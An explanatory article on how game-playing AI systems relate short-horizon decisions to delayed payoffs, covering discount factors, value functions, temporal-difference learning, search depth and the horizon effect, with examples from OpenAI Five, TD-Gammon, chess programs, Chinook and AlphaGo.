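# Short-horizon decisions with delayed payoffs in game-playing AI, and the effect of limited observation windows

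## The different lengths of time involved in one decision

In matches in 2018, OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that play the video game Dota 2, repeatedly gave up its own "safe lane", the route where a team can usually gather gold at the least risk, to take control of the enemy's safe lane. OpenAI (2018) reported that this forced the fighting onto the side that was harder for its opponents to defend.

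Game-playing programs often make moves that look wrong at the time but turn out to have prepared an advantage. OpenAI Five is a clear example because it chose an action several times a second without searching through possible futures. Can a system that decides one step at a time be acting for a benefit that arrives only minutes later?

A game-playing system may be called short-sighted because it calculates only a few moves ahead, its objective gives little weight to distant rewards, it sees little of the game, or it learned from brief stretches of play. A system can be tightly limited in one of these ways and hardly limited in another. The person who calls it short-sighted may also have watched only a brief clip.

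### Reward, return and value

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. At each step the game is in some *state*, such as the arrangement of the pieces in chess, or the position, health and possessions of every unit in Dota. The system observes some or all of that state and chooses an action using its *policy*, a rule that maps observations to actions. The game then moves to a new state, and the system receives a *reward*, a number that may be zero for long stretches. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. For Dota, OpenAI based most of the reward on quantities that human players watch during a game, such as a hero's wealth, kills and deaths.

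Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, each weighted according to its delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return at step t, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward immediately after the move at that step. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. When γ = 0, only the first term remains, and the system is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses moves only by their immediate reward. When γ = 1, a reward at the end of the game counts as much as an immediate one.

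A *value function* estimates the expected return from a state or, in some systems, the chance of winning from it. A position may bring no reward for the next fifty moves and still have a high value because rewards usually follow later. The value of one state depends on the value of the next (the Bellman equation gives the exact relation), so a system with good estimates can compare moves by the states they immediately lead to.

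### Five lengths that "short" can refer to

*Look-ahead depth* is the number of future moves that a system works through before it chooses. In chess, as Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes the usual device, a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and puts a heuristic score on the positions it reaches there, which keeps the search to a manageable size. OpenAI Five had no search, so its explicit look-ahead depth was zero. (A network could still work through moves internally, which is a separate and harder question.)

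The *objective horizon* is how far ahead rewards still count appreciably in the return. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates its effect with a choice between two branches, varying the discount factor γ while the game and everything the player can see stay the same. One branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². That return is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, 4.5 at γ = 0.9, and 0 at γ = 1, where the gain and the loss cancel. The best policy takes this branch for middling values of γ and the other branch for very small and very large ones. A longer horizon can therefore make a branch with a delayed reward less attractive, because it also gives more weight to delayed losses.

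The *observation window* is the part of the game, in space and in past time, that the player can use when making a decision. A chess player sees the whole board, but a Dota team sees only the area around its own units and buildings, with fog covering the rest of the map. What the team saw a minute ago may be its only clue to where an enemy is now. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines OpenAI Five's policy as a function of the whole history of observations, and the network carries an internal memory from step to step.

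The *training window* is the stretch of play used for a single learning update. OpenAI Five learned from 16-step segments, each about two seconds of play, although its games lasted around 45 minutes.

The *judging window* is the stretch of play that an observer, either a person or a program, sees before rating a move. In the first game of OpenAI Five's 2019 match against the world champions, two of its heroes attacked a tower and opposing heroes chased them off. Half a minute later, the computer-controlled soldiers on OpenAI Five's side brought the tower down. An observer whose clip ended with the retreat would see a failed attack. With another minute of play, the observer would also see the tower fall, but still couldn't tell how much the attack contributed.

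The information visible to the observer within that stretch also matters. Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) described the early phase of the system's games as chaotic, with gold and experience spread across the five heroes far more evenly than in human teams. The system's total was still generally higher than the human team's. The broadcast did not show the difference in experience, so spectators had to infer the lead from the heroes' levels.

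OpenAI Five used no search and trained on two-second pieces of play, but its objective counted rewards minutes ahead. A chess program could just as easily do the opposite, searching ten moves deep with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 per move. It would work out the tenth move in full but give a reward there 1/512 of the weight of an immediate one. Calling either system "short-horizon" would be misleading without specifying which length the term refers to.

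### Turning the discount factor into time

A discount factor applies per step, so it gives no duration until one knows how long a step lasts. A reward k steps further off carries γᵏ times the weight. Setting γᵏ equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the *half-life* of a reward in steps:

k = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

Dota runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds. During training, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life almost sevenfold, from 346 steps (about 46 seconds) to 2,310 steps (about five minutes). OpenAI reported that the longest half-life in the paper that introduced its training algorithm was half a second.

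The other common measure is the step length divided by (1 − γ). The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so this is the total weight of the future expressed as a length of time. It always comes out longer than the half-life. A reward at that distance keeps about 37% of its weight, and for γ close to 1 the half-life is about 0.69 times as long. Hutter tabulates the two side by side, calling the half-life the "effective horizon" and the other the "quasi-horizon". Berner and colleagues use the second measure, and say that the horizon in their long training run of 2018–19 rose from 60 to 840 seconds. Anyone who sets those 840 seconds beside the "five minutes" of OpenAI's 2018 post is comparing two different quantities. On a common scale the objective horizon had a little less than doubled:

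| Discount factor at 0.133 seconds a step | Half-life | Step length ÷ (1 − γ) | Weight left on a reward ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 (start of the 2018 schedule) | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | 0.01% |
| 0.9997 (end of the 2018 schedule) | 5.1 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 26% |
| 0.99984 (end of the 2018–19 run) | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes | 49% |

Rewards still count beyond either figure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that contains all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, that number is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up to a whole step, and the half-life is the case ε = 1/2. With ε = 5%, the system at γ = 0.9997 has a horizon of 22 minutes. A win 45 minutes away carries only about a quarter of one per cent of the weight of an immediate reward, so at the start of a game that long,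 nearly all of the weight falls on rewards that come before the win.

An agent that counts rewards only over a fixed number of steps can postpone acting forever, although such a cut-off is easier to understand than discounting. Hutter gives an example in which an agent receives nothing until it first chooses a certain action, then receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the turn on which it chose that action. Suppose the agent considers only the current turn and the next. Acting now would give it (k − 1)/k, but acting next turn would give it slightly more, k/(k + 1), so it decides to wait. It makes the same choice every turn and never receives the reward. If rewards are instead discounted by a constant factor γ per turn, the gain from waiting eventually becomes smaller than the loss from discounting. At γ = 0.95, the agent acts on turn five and has no reason to change that plan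 before then.

Discounting has its own drawback, because any effective horizon is too short for some task. In Hutter's example, a horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely too short for chess. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also values gaining information, on small problems where the agent must look several times before it can tell which situation it is in. At γ = 0.9, a half-life of under seven steps, the two agents behaved identically. They looked about six times in a diagnosis task and about twice in a task of choosing among options with unknown payoffs. At γ = 0.99, a half-life of 69 steps, the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the choice task. Here a short objective horizon also kept the observation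 window small, since the benefit of looking comes only later.

### A move that pays later, and a move made because it pays later

A *locally costly move* is one that scores worse than an available alternative over the next few steps. Whether a move qualifies depends on which score is used and how many steps are counted. For example, OpenAI Five's heroes often stopped collecting gold to group up and attack towers. This sacrificed gold over the next minute, but it may not have lowered their chance of winning, even at first.

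One can check whether such a move is good in the long run by comparing what follows it with what follows the alternative. But this is a fact about the game, and no amount of winning establishes that the system made the move *because of* the later payoff. OpenAI moved towards that claim about its system when it observed that the system gave up short-term gold for control of the map, as professionals commonly do. It took this to strengthen its belief that the system "is truly optimizing over a long horizon".

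The objective's five-minute half-life makes that reading plausible, but it is still an inference, and OpenAI's own documents suggest other explanations. In the Benchmark games, which OpenAI arranged against top players for early August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. OpenAI later removed that rule. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results*, the steady supply of healing items led the system to develop its signature high-pressure style. Relentless attacks that look like long-range strategy may therefore owe a good deal to a rule that made attacking easier. Berner and colleagues add that the reward for intermediate gains probably influenced the style of play. They also ask whether the system was planning to attack a tower or just dealing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds, which is hard to determine because the attacks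 look the same in both cases.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable definition of acting "because" of an outcome. An agent that chose one action over another intended an outcome if the rejected action would have served the agent equally well, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, since he would not bother with the fire if the money were certain to come anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

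The same question can be asked about the safe lane. Suppose OpenAI Five could have kept its heroes in their own lane and still been certain of the later advantage. If staying would then have been as good as leaving by the system's own objective, the later advantage was the reason for leaving. If leaving would still have been better, something else contributed, such as an early kill. Actions often have several payoffs, none of which would be enough alone. For those cases, Ward and colleagues guarantee a whole set of outcomes and look for the smallest set that makes the alternative equally good. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts a closely related definition to settings with several decision-makers, and also requires that the action can bring about the outcome.

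Intention in this sense depends on what the agent believes, and therefore on its observation window. A hero that fires into the fog for some other reason and happens to kill an unseen opponent has gained from the shot without intending the kill. Conversely, a system can make a move for the sake of a later payoff that never arrives.

The definition of intention does not require a system to search or deliberate, so a network that maps observations directly to moves can satisfy it. Inferring intentions from behaviour is harder. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural version of the definition agrees with the one based on the agent's beliefs and utility when the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. A network whose training has ended may not meet that condition. It may keep giving up its safe lane in a game where the sacrifice no longer brings any benefit,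 even if it learned the move because of the later payoff.

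## How a one-step choice can serve a distant payoff

Comparing moves by the positions they lead to can give the best possible play over a whole game, provided that the values of those positions are exact. The *optimal value function*, written V*, gives the expected return from each state when the player makes the best available move from then on. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

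Here s is the current state, a is an action, R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over every possible next state, and maxₐ selects the action that makes the bracketed expression largest.

The equation includes only one move, but V*(s′) obeys the same equation one step later, so it already includes the rewards for later moves until the game ends. A player that knows V* therefore gains nothing by searching further ahead. Researchers call its choice *greedy*, but it is not myopic, because it counts the value of the next state as well as the immediate reward. Singh and Yee (1994) state in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that a greedy policy earns the values used to choose its moves if and only if those values are V*, in which case any greedy policy is optimal.

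### Take or invest

Suppose a player has two moves. "Take" gives +1 and ends the game. "Invest" gives −1 now and +10 after n steps, with no decisions in between. Taking is worth 1 and investing is worth −1 + 10γⁿ.

With γ = 0.9 and n = 10, investing is worth −1 + 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 2.49, so the player should invest. With γ = 0.8 it is worth 0.07, so the player should take. Investing is the better choice whenever γⁿ exceeds 0.2, which allows a delay of up to 7 steps at γ = 0.8, 15 at γ = 0.9 and 160 at γ = 0.99. In every case, investing leaves the player two points worse off than taking until the 10 arrives.

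The player can make the same decision by looking one step ahead if it knows the value of the position just after investing. At γ = 0.9 that position is worth 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87, so the player compares 1 with −1 + 0.9 × 3.87 = 2.49. It needs no record of the ten steps or of the 10 at the end. A player that worked through all ten steps would make the same move, so an observer cannot tell from the move alone which kind of player made it.

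### How the payoff travels back

The player still has to get the 3.87 from somewhere. *Temporal-difference learning* builds up such values from experience by comparing each estimate with the next one. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it changes the estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Using V(s′) in place of rewards the player has not yet seen is called *bootstrapping*.

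The positions after investing are numbered 1 to 10, and the +10 arrives on the move out of position 10. Every estimate starts at zero, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The player goes through the whole line repeatedly, updating each position's estimate as it leaves that position.

| Pass | Position whose estimate changes | New estimate | Apparent worth of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.00 | −1.00 |
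| 2 | 9 | 9.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.56 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.30 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.87 | 2.49 |

The first nine passes of learning don't change the preferred move, but the tenth does. With a learning rate of 0.5, the change takes 20 passes, because each update to a position makes up only half of the difference.

The example also assumes that something makes the player invest during those passes. A player that always chose greedily would compare −1 with +1, take every time, and never discover the 10. Learners therefore need *exploration*, which means sometimes trying moves that currently look worse.

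### TD-Gammon

The best-known early success of this method was a backgammon program. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its neural network, which estimated the expected outcome of a position, including whether the winner would earn double stakes. On each turn the program scored the position after every legal move and chose the move that scored highest. It played both sides of its training games, starting from random play, and received a reward only when a game ended. A normal game between people lasts 50 to 60 steps. The update had no discount factor, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1.

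TD-Gammon used a version of the method called TD(λ), which also corrects the estimates of earlier positions, multiplying the correction by λ for each step back. This speeds up *credit assignment*, working out which earlier moves contributed to a later result. In the take-or-invest example, the full 3.87 would reach position 1 on the first pass with λ = 1, but only 1.50 would with λ = 0.9, which is still too little to change the decision.

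Deep search was impractical in backgammon because 21 possible dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, give several hundred continuations per turn. TD-Gammon 1.0 nevertheless lost only 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. But the program also used a shallow search from version 2.0 onward, so version 1.0 is better evidence of what one-step choice can do. Its inputs, however, included features that Tesauro had designed by hand. A network given only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games.

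Some of TD-Gammon's choices went against expert opinion. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which exposes a piece to attack for the chance of quickly building a strong position. TD-Gammon's estimates favored "splitting" the two rearmost pieces instead, which suggested that slotting's later advantage was not worth the immediate risk. Tournament players came to adopt splitting.

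TD-Gammon could also recommend a move that looked like a concession. In the final match of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon instead recommended giving up a defensive point that experts valued for one they thought inferior. Tesauro compared the two moves with a *rollout*, in which a program plays each position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. TD-Gammon's move scored nearly a tenth of a point better. Because TD-Gammon itself played the rollout games, the test was not independent of its style of play, but it measured final results rather than the network's first estimate.

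Backgammon also suits this kind of learning. Tesauro points out that the dice lead the program into varied positions, which provides the exploration that the take-or-invest player lacked. The dice also help even random games end, so the program receives its final reward. In a game without dice, two copies of a poor player might repeat the same few positions indefinitely.

### When the estimate is wrong

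A one-step player depends entirely on its estimates. In the example, the player switches from investing to taking when its estimate for position 1 falls below 2.22, since −1 + 0.9 × 2.22 = 1. The true value is 3.87, so the estimate must be more than 1.65 too low to cause this mistake. An overestimate would do no harm here, because investing is already the right move.

Singh and Yee prove a general limit on the damage. If no estimate differs from V* by more than ε, a greedy player loses at most

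2γε / (1 − γ)

of expected return from any state. To see why, consider one wrong choice. At worst, the state after the better move looks ε worse than it is, and the state after the chosen move looks ε better. Both states are one step away, so the mistake costs at most 2γε. The player might make a mistake of that size at every step, and the discounted total of all those losses is 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the limit above.

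The limit grows quickly with the horizon, from 18ε at γ = 0.9 to 198ε at γ = 0.99 and about 6,700ε at γ = 0.9997, the value OpenAI Five reached in 2018. Actual losses can be far smaller. In the example, an error of just over 1.65 gives a limit of about 30, but the player loses only 1.49 because it has one decision to make and only one of the two moves depends on an estimate.

Measuring the error ε directly requires knowing V*, but an upper bound comes from measuring how much one more Bellman update would change the estimates. If the largest change is d, then ε is at most d/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, estimates that would change by at most 0.01 could therefore still be wrong by as much as 1. Bootstrapping carries this risk because small errors can accumulate along a long chain of estimates that each look consistent with their neighbours.

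Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little return and still fail the task completely. Suppose the only reward is 10 for reaching a goal 60 steps away. At γ = 0.9, that reward is worth only 0.02 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses almost no return. Their theorem concerns average results. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis to tasks in which the player guards against the worst outcome, as it might against a strong opponent.

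The choice of move depends on how the estimates rank the alternatives. Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on finer differences. The positions it compared on any one turn were very similar, so the errors in their estimates were also similar and largely cancelled out.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that even very poor value estimates can rank moves correctly. They computed exact values for 155 simplified games and puzzles without chance events, including short versions of Atari games. In 104 of the 155, a player that chose each move as if all later moves would be random played optimally. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

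Random continuations work when good play does not depend on a long, exact sequence. In the take-or-invest example, the player has no decisions to make after investing, so a random player collects the 10 as surely as an expert. Suppose instead that each of the ten later positions offers two moves, one of which forfeits the investment. A random player would collect the 10 once in 1,024 attempts on average, and investing would look worth almost exactly −1. Even with perfect play at nine of the ten positions and a random choice at the other, investing would look worth 0.74, less than the 1 from taking.

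Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a measure of difficulty called the "effective horizon". It is roughly how many moves ahead a player must search exhaustively before random continuations rank its options correctly, with an allowance for how many continuations it must sample. The measure is unrelated to discounting, and their experiments use γ = 1. If every good move earns 1 but the game awards the total only at the end, the reward is delayed as long as possible, but the effective horizon stays short because random continuations reach the end of the game and so include the reward. They put the effective horizon for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway at no more than 10.2.

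A player can also rely less on its value estimate by looking a few moves ahead before applying it. In a navigation task, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a planner using learned values did much better with five steps of look-ahead than with one, but nine steps brought no further gain in the end.

### Why a shorter horizon can play better

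A short objective horizon can help a player that has little data, even when its aim is the total over a long game. Suppose the investment pays off only one time in four. At γ = 0.9, investing is then worth −0.13, and the player should take. But a player that has tried investing once, and happened to be paid, would estimate its worth at 2.49 and invest. At γ = 0.8, the player would take regardless of that trial's result, because investing would be worth only 0.07 even if the payoff were certain. The shorter horizon prevents the mistake here, but it would reduce the player's return by 1.49, measured at γ = 0.9, if the investment always paid.

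In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this trade-off by separating the γ used for planning from the γ used to judge the results. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, estimated the rules of each from 5 to 50 short runs of random play, and found the best policy for those estimated rules at various planning values of γ. They then scored each policy under the true rules with γ = 0.99. As the planning γ increased, the loss typically fell and then rose. The best planning γ averaged well below 0.99 and increased with the amount of data.

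Their explanation is *overfitting*, in which a learner mistakes accidents of a small sample for real patterns. A longer horizon leaves more policies in contention. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 possible policies. At γ = 0, knowing the rewards settles which one is best (unless there are ties), so errors about how the game moves from state to state cannot matter. For γ close enough to 1, at least 256 policies could be best, depending on those movements, as long as some state offers less than the highest reward. The data must then pick out the right one. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the loss is no more than

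Rmax(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN / p) / 2n]

Here γₑ is the discount factor for judging results, γ is the one for planning, and Rmax is the largest reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be best at that γ, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The left-hand term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which is zero when γ equals γₑ. The right-hand term is the loss from poor data, which grows with γ and shrinks as n increases.

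Later work clarifies when the effect is strong. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number of candidate policies appears to grow gradually with γ, which makes γ a practical way to control overfitting. *POMRL* (2022) found that correct prior knowledge of a game's rules lengthens the best planning horizon, just as more data does. A single horizon for the whole game may also be too crude. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) set the horizon for each state according to how much error builds up around it, which made learning more efficient.

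Look-ahead depth can show the same pattern, because each predicted step adds error to the next. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the number of steps a trained planner looked ahead in four control tasks. The best number was between 6 and 14. At 20 steps, results on three tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the planner's usual 6.

Limited observation can also favour a short objective horizon. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) took 10,000 random problems with ten states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. As the player saw less, the discount factor γ above which its best policy stopped changing tended to fall. When every state looked the same, γ = 0 was enough. They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart. The longest horizon did best with perfect sensors, but a shorter one could do better with slightly noisy sensors,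 and no horizon worked with very noisy ones.

The information-seeking agent in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* gained its advantage only with a long horizon, but it could combine clues from several observations. The player in Lefebvre and Durand's random problems chose from its latest observation alone. A short horizon therefore does less harm when the player cannot learn more about its situation.

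### Moving the payoff into the present

A designer can also help a short-sighted player by changing the rewards. *Potential-based reward shaping* adds the following amount to the reward for each move from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The *potential* Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The γΦ(s′) added on entering a state cancels the Φ(s′) subtracted on leaving it, because the subtraction comes one step later and is discounted by another factor of γ. If the potential is zero when the game ends, only the starting state's potential remains in the total, and no move can affect it.

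In the take-or-invest example, let Φ equal the true value of each of the ten positions after investing, and zero at the start and the end. At γ = 0.9, investing now brings an immediate reward of −1 + 0.9 × 3.87 = 2.49. Every later step brings zero, including the last, where a potential of 10 offsets the reward of 10. Taking still brings 1, so even a myopic player would invest.

An ordinary bonus can change which move is best. At γ = 0.8, where taking is the better move, a bonus of 2 for investing would raise the value of investing from 0.07 to 2.07 and make it the better move instead. A player rewarded for each step towards a goal, with no penalty for stepping away, could earn more by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of this kind to bonuses without the difference form, and show that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best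 move unchanged unless the designer knows more about the game. OpenAI's rewards for wealth and kills in Dota would carry this guarantee only if they had the difference form.

Φ is hard to choose because the ideal potential is the value function the player is trying to learn. Ng and colleagues suggest approximating it based on the distance to a goal or the subgoals already reached. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the initial estimates. In the example, the estimate at position 1 would start at 3.87 instead of taking ten passes to reach it.

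Learned rewards can also make up for a horizon that is too short, though without the same guarantee. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports a control task on which a standard algorithm failed when γ was above 0.99, even though the task needed a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99, training on learned substitute rewards raised the average total from about 3,200 to about 3,400. Learned rewards also helped at lower values of γ, but suitable ones became harder to learn as γ fell, and the results varied more from run to run.

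## What a limited search depth does to play

A player with poor value estimates can make up for some of the error by searching. In *depth-limited search*, the program lists every legal move from the current position, every reply to each of those, and so on for a fixed number of moves. It then scores the last positions it reaches and carries those scores back to the start. A position where the program is to move gets the score of its best continuation, and a position where the opponent is to move gets the score of the continuation worst for the program. The program then plays the move with the highest score. Chess programmers measure depth in *ply*, where one ply is a move by one player.

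In the take-or-invest example, there is no opponent, and the program adds up the discounted rewards along each line. The 10 arrives on the eleventh move, counting the investment as the first. A program that scores its last positions as zero rates investing at −1 at every depth from 1 to 10, so it takes the +1. At depth 11, with γ = 0.9, it rates investing at 2.49 and invests. A program with correct values for its last positions would invest at depth 1.

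Most programs' estimates lie between these extremes. At depth 10, the program applies its estimate to the last position before the payoff and still invests if that estimate is up to 4.26 too low, compared with 1.65 at depth 1. The tolerance grows because each extra move of search multiplies the weight of the final estimate by γ.

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a d-step search chooses the same move as a one-step search whose estimates have already gone through d − 1 Bellman updates. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so an error of ε shrinks to at most γᵈ⁻¹ε. Putting this into Singh and Yee's one-step limit gives a maximum loss of

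2γᵈε / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, increasing d from 1 to 10 lowers the limit from 18ε to 7ε. At γ = 0.99, it falls only from 198ε to 181ε. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, as shrinking the error by a factor of γ per level. But a chess program that values a win equally whenever it comes has γ = 1, so this argument doesn't show that search reduces its error. Search helps such a program mainly by reaching positions that are easier to score, such as those where an exchange of pieces has finished.

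The limit above applies to a player that searches again before every move. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives a smaller limit, with 1 − γᵈ in the denominator, which comes to 19ε at γ = 0.99 and d = 10. The same reasoning produces this limit if the player carries out all d planned moves before searching again. A player that searches before every move can make a new mistake each time about what lies just beyond the last position it searched.

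### Pushing a loss beyond the horizon

Early chess programs made this kind of repeated mistake. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named it the *horizon effect*. It occurs when a program stops searching at a fixed point and scores the position without considering what happens afterwards.

Programmers of the time already had a partial remedy called *quiescence search*, which continues past the normal depth, usually considering only captures, until no remaining capture would change the score. Without it, a search that stopped just after a queen captured a protected rook would count the captured rook but not the coming loss of the queen.

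Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), shows why this was not enough. In his example, a black pawn attacks White's bishop. The bishop can retreat, but Black then traps it by advancing another pawn. A program searching three ply finds that the retreat fails, so it tries a pawn advance that attacks a black knight. Black's best reply is to capture that pawn, and White then retreats the bishop. This uses up the three ply, and the quiescence search ignores Black's trapping move because it is not a capture. The program therefore evaluates the line as saving the bishop and losing only a pawn.

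The bishop is still in danger on the program's next turn, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to a hopeless position.

The program sacrifices a pawn and then a rook. These sacrifices score well only because they use up moves, which pushes the loss of the bishop past the point where the search stops. They prepare nothing, though to an observer they could look like the start of an attack.

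Berliner also described a "positive" horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain too early. In one endgame, White can use two quiet bishop moves to force a pawn through to become a queen. A three-ply search does not reach the promotion, so it pushes the pawn at once, which lets Black give up a knight for it and leaves White with a much harder win.

The same limit kept programs from finding real sacrifices. Berliner describes a position in which White gives up the queen and forces checkmate nine moves later, 19 ply in total. A former world champion found this sequence while playing 20 games at once. A program that considers ten moves at every turn must examine 100,000 lines to reach five ply, about the depth limit at the time, but 10¹⁹ lines to reach that checkmate.

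As one remedy, Richard Greenblatt's 1967 chess program searched a newly preferred line two ply further before accepting it. This exposes the false rescue of the bishop, but it fails when the opponent's threat takes two moves to carry out. Berliner argued that searching deeper could not solve the problem. His program, CAPS-II, regularly reached ten ply by searching only moves relevant to a problem it had identified, but it did not play a good complete game.

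Players could exploit the effect. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) republishes a 1983 account of a game against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer. The computer had a trapped knight and could have won easily by abandoning it. Friedel left the knight uncaptured to maintain the threat. The computer gave up two pawns to postpone losing the knight, and the game became a draw.

### Twenty moves deep when sixty were needed

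Searching deeper does not help if the decisive event is still beyond the search depth. In 1990, the checkers program Chinook played a 14-game match against Marion Tinsley, who lost only seven games in 45 years. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, recalls making the program's tenth move in one game and hearing Tinsley reply, "You're going to regret that". Chinook was searching 20 moves deep and scored the position in its own favor.

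Several moves later the score fell to even, then turned in Tinsley's favor, and Chinook's side eventually resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that he had seen to the end of the game and knew on move 11 that he would win. According to Schaeffer, Chinook would have had to look 60 moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost.

Chinook's mistake was to overestimate the positions at the end of its search. Unlike the program in the bishop example, it was not sacrificing anything to delay a loss. Schaeffer attributes Tinsley's judgment to decades of study, which gave him an immediate sense of whether a position was safe. In take-or-invest terms, Tinsley had a better estimate and so needed less search, although he also seems, from his notes, to have calculated a great deal.

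Schaeffer then spent years removing the need for estimates. *How Checkers Was Solved* recounts that he published a solution of checkers in 2007. Solving most games is impossible, so a program must still decide where to search and how to score the positions it finds.

### AlphaGo's moves 37 and 87

In Go, the number of possible moves makes it impractical to search every line even to a modest depth. Programs instead use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which examines promising lines more deeply than others. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a cycle that the program repeats until it runs out of time:

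1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree of lines it has already examined. At each turn it chooses the move with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average result after that move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position before it. The constant c controls how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried.
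2. When it reaches a new position, the program estimates its value and adds it to the tree. The estimate may come from random games played to the end, a hand-written formula or a neural network.
3. The program includes this estimate in the average of every position along the path.

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, added a *policy network* that suggests moves and a *value network* that predicts the winner. The policy network learned from human games, and its probability for a move scaled the exploration bonus in the first step. The search therefore began with moves a strong human would likely play, but could switch to others if the results were poor.

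In March 2016, AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. A move with a 30% probability would have started with an exploration bonus 3,000 times as large. For the search to correct the policy network's first guess and choose move 37, the positions after that move had to keep scoring well enough to overcome this disadvantage.

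AlphaGo won the game, but one win is not enough to tell how much Move 37 contributed. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that training involves several sources of randomness, so a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might have chosen a different move.

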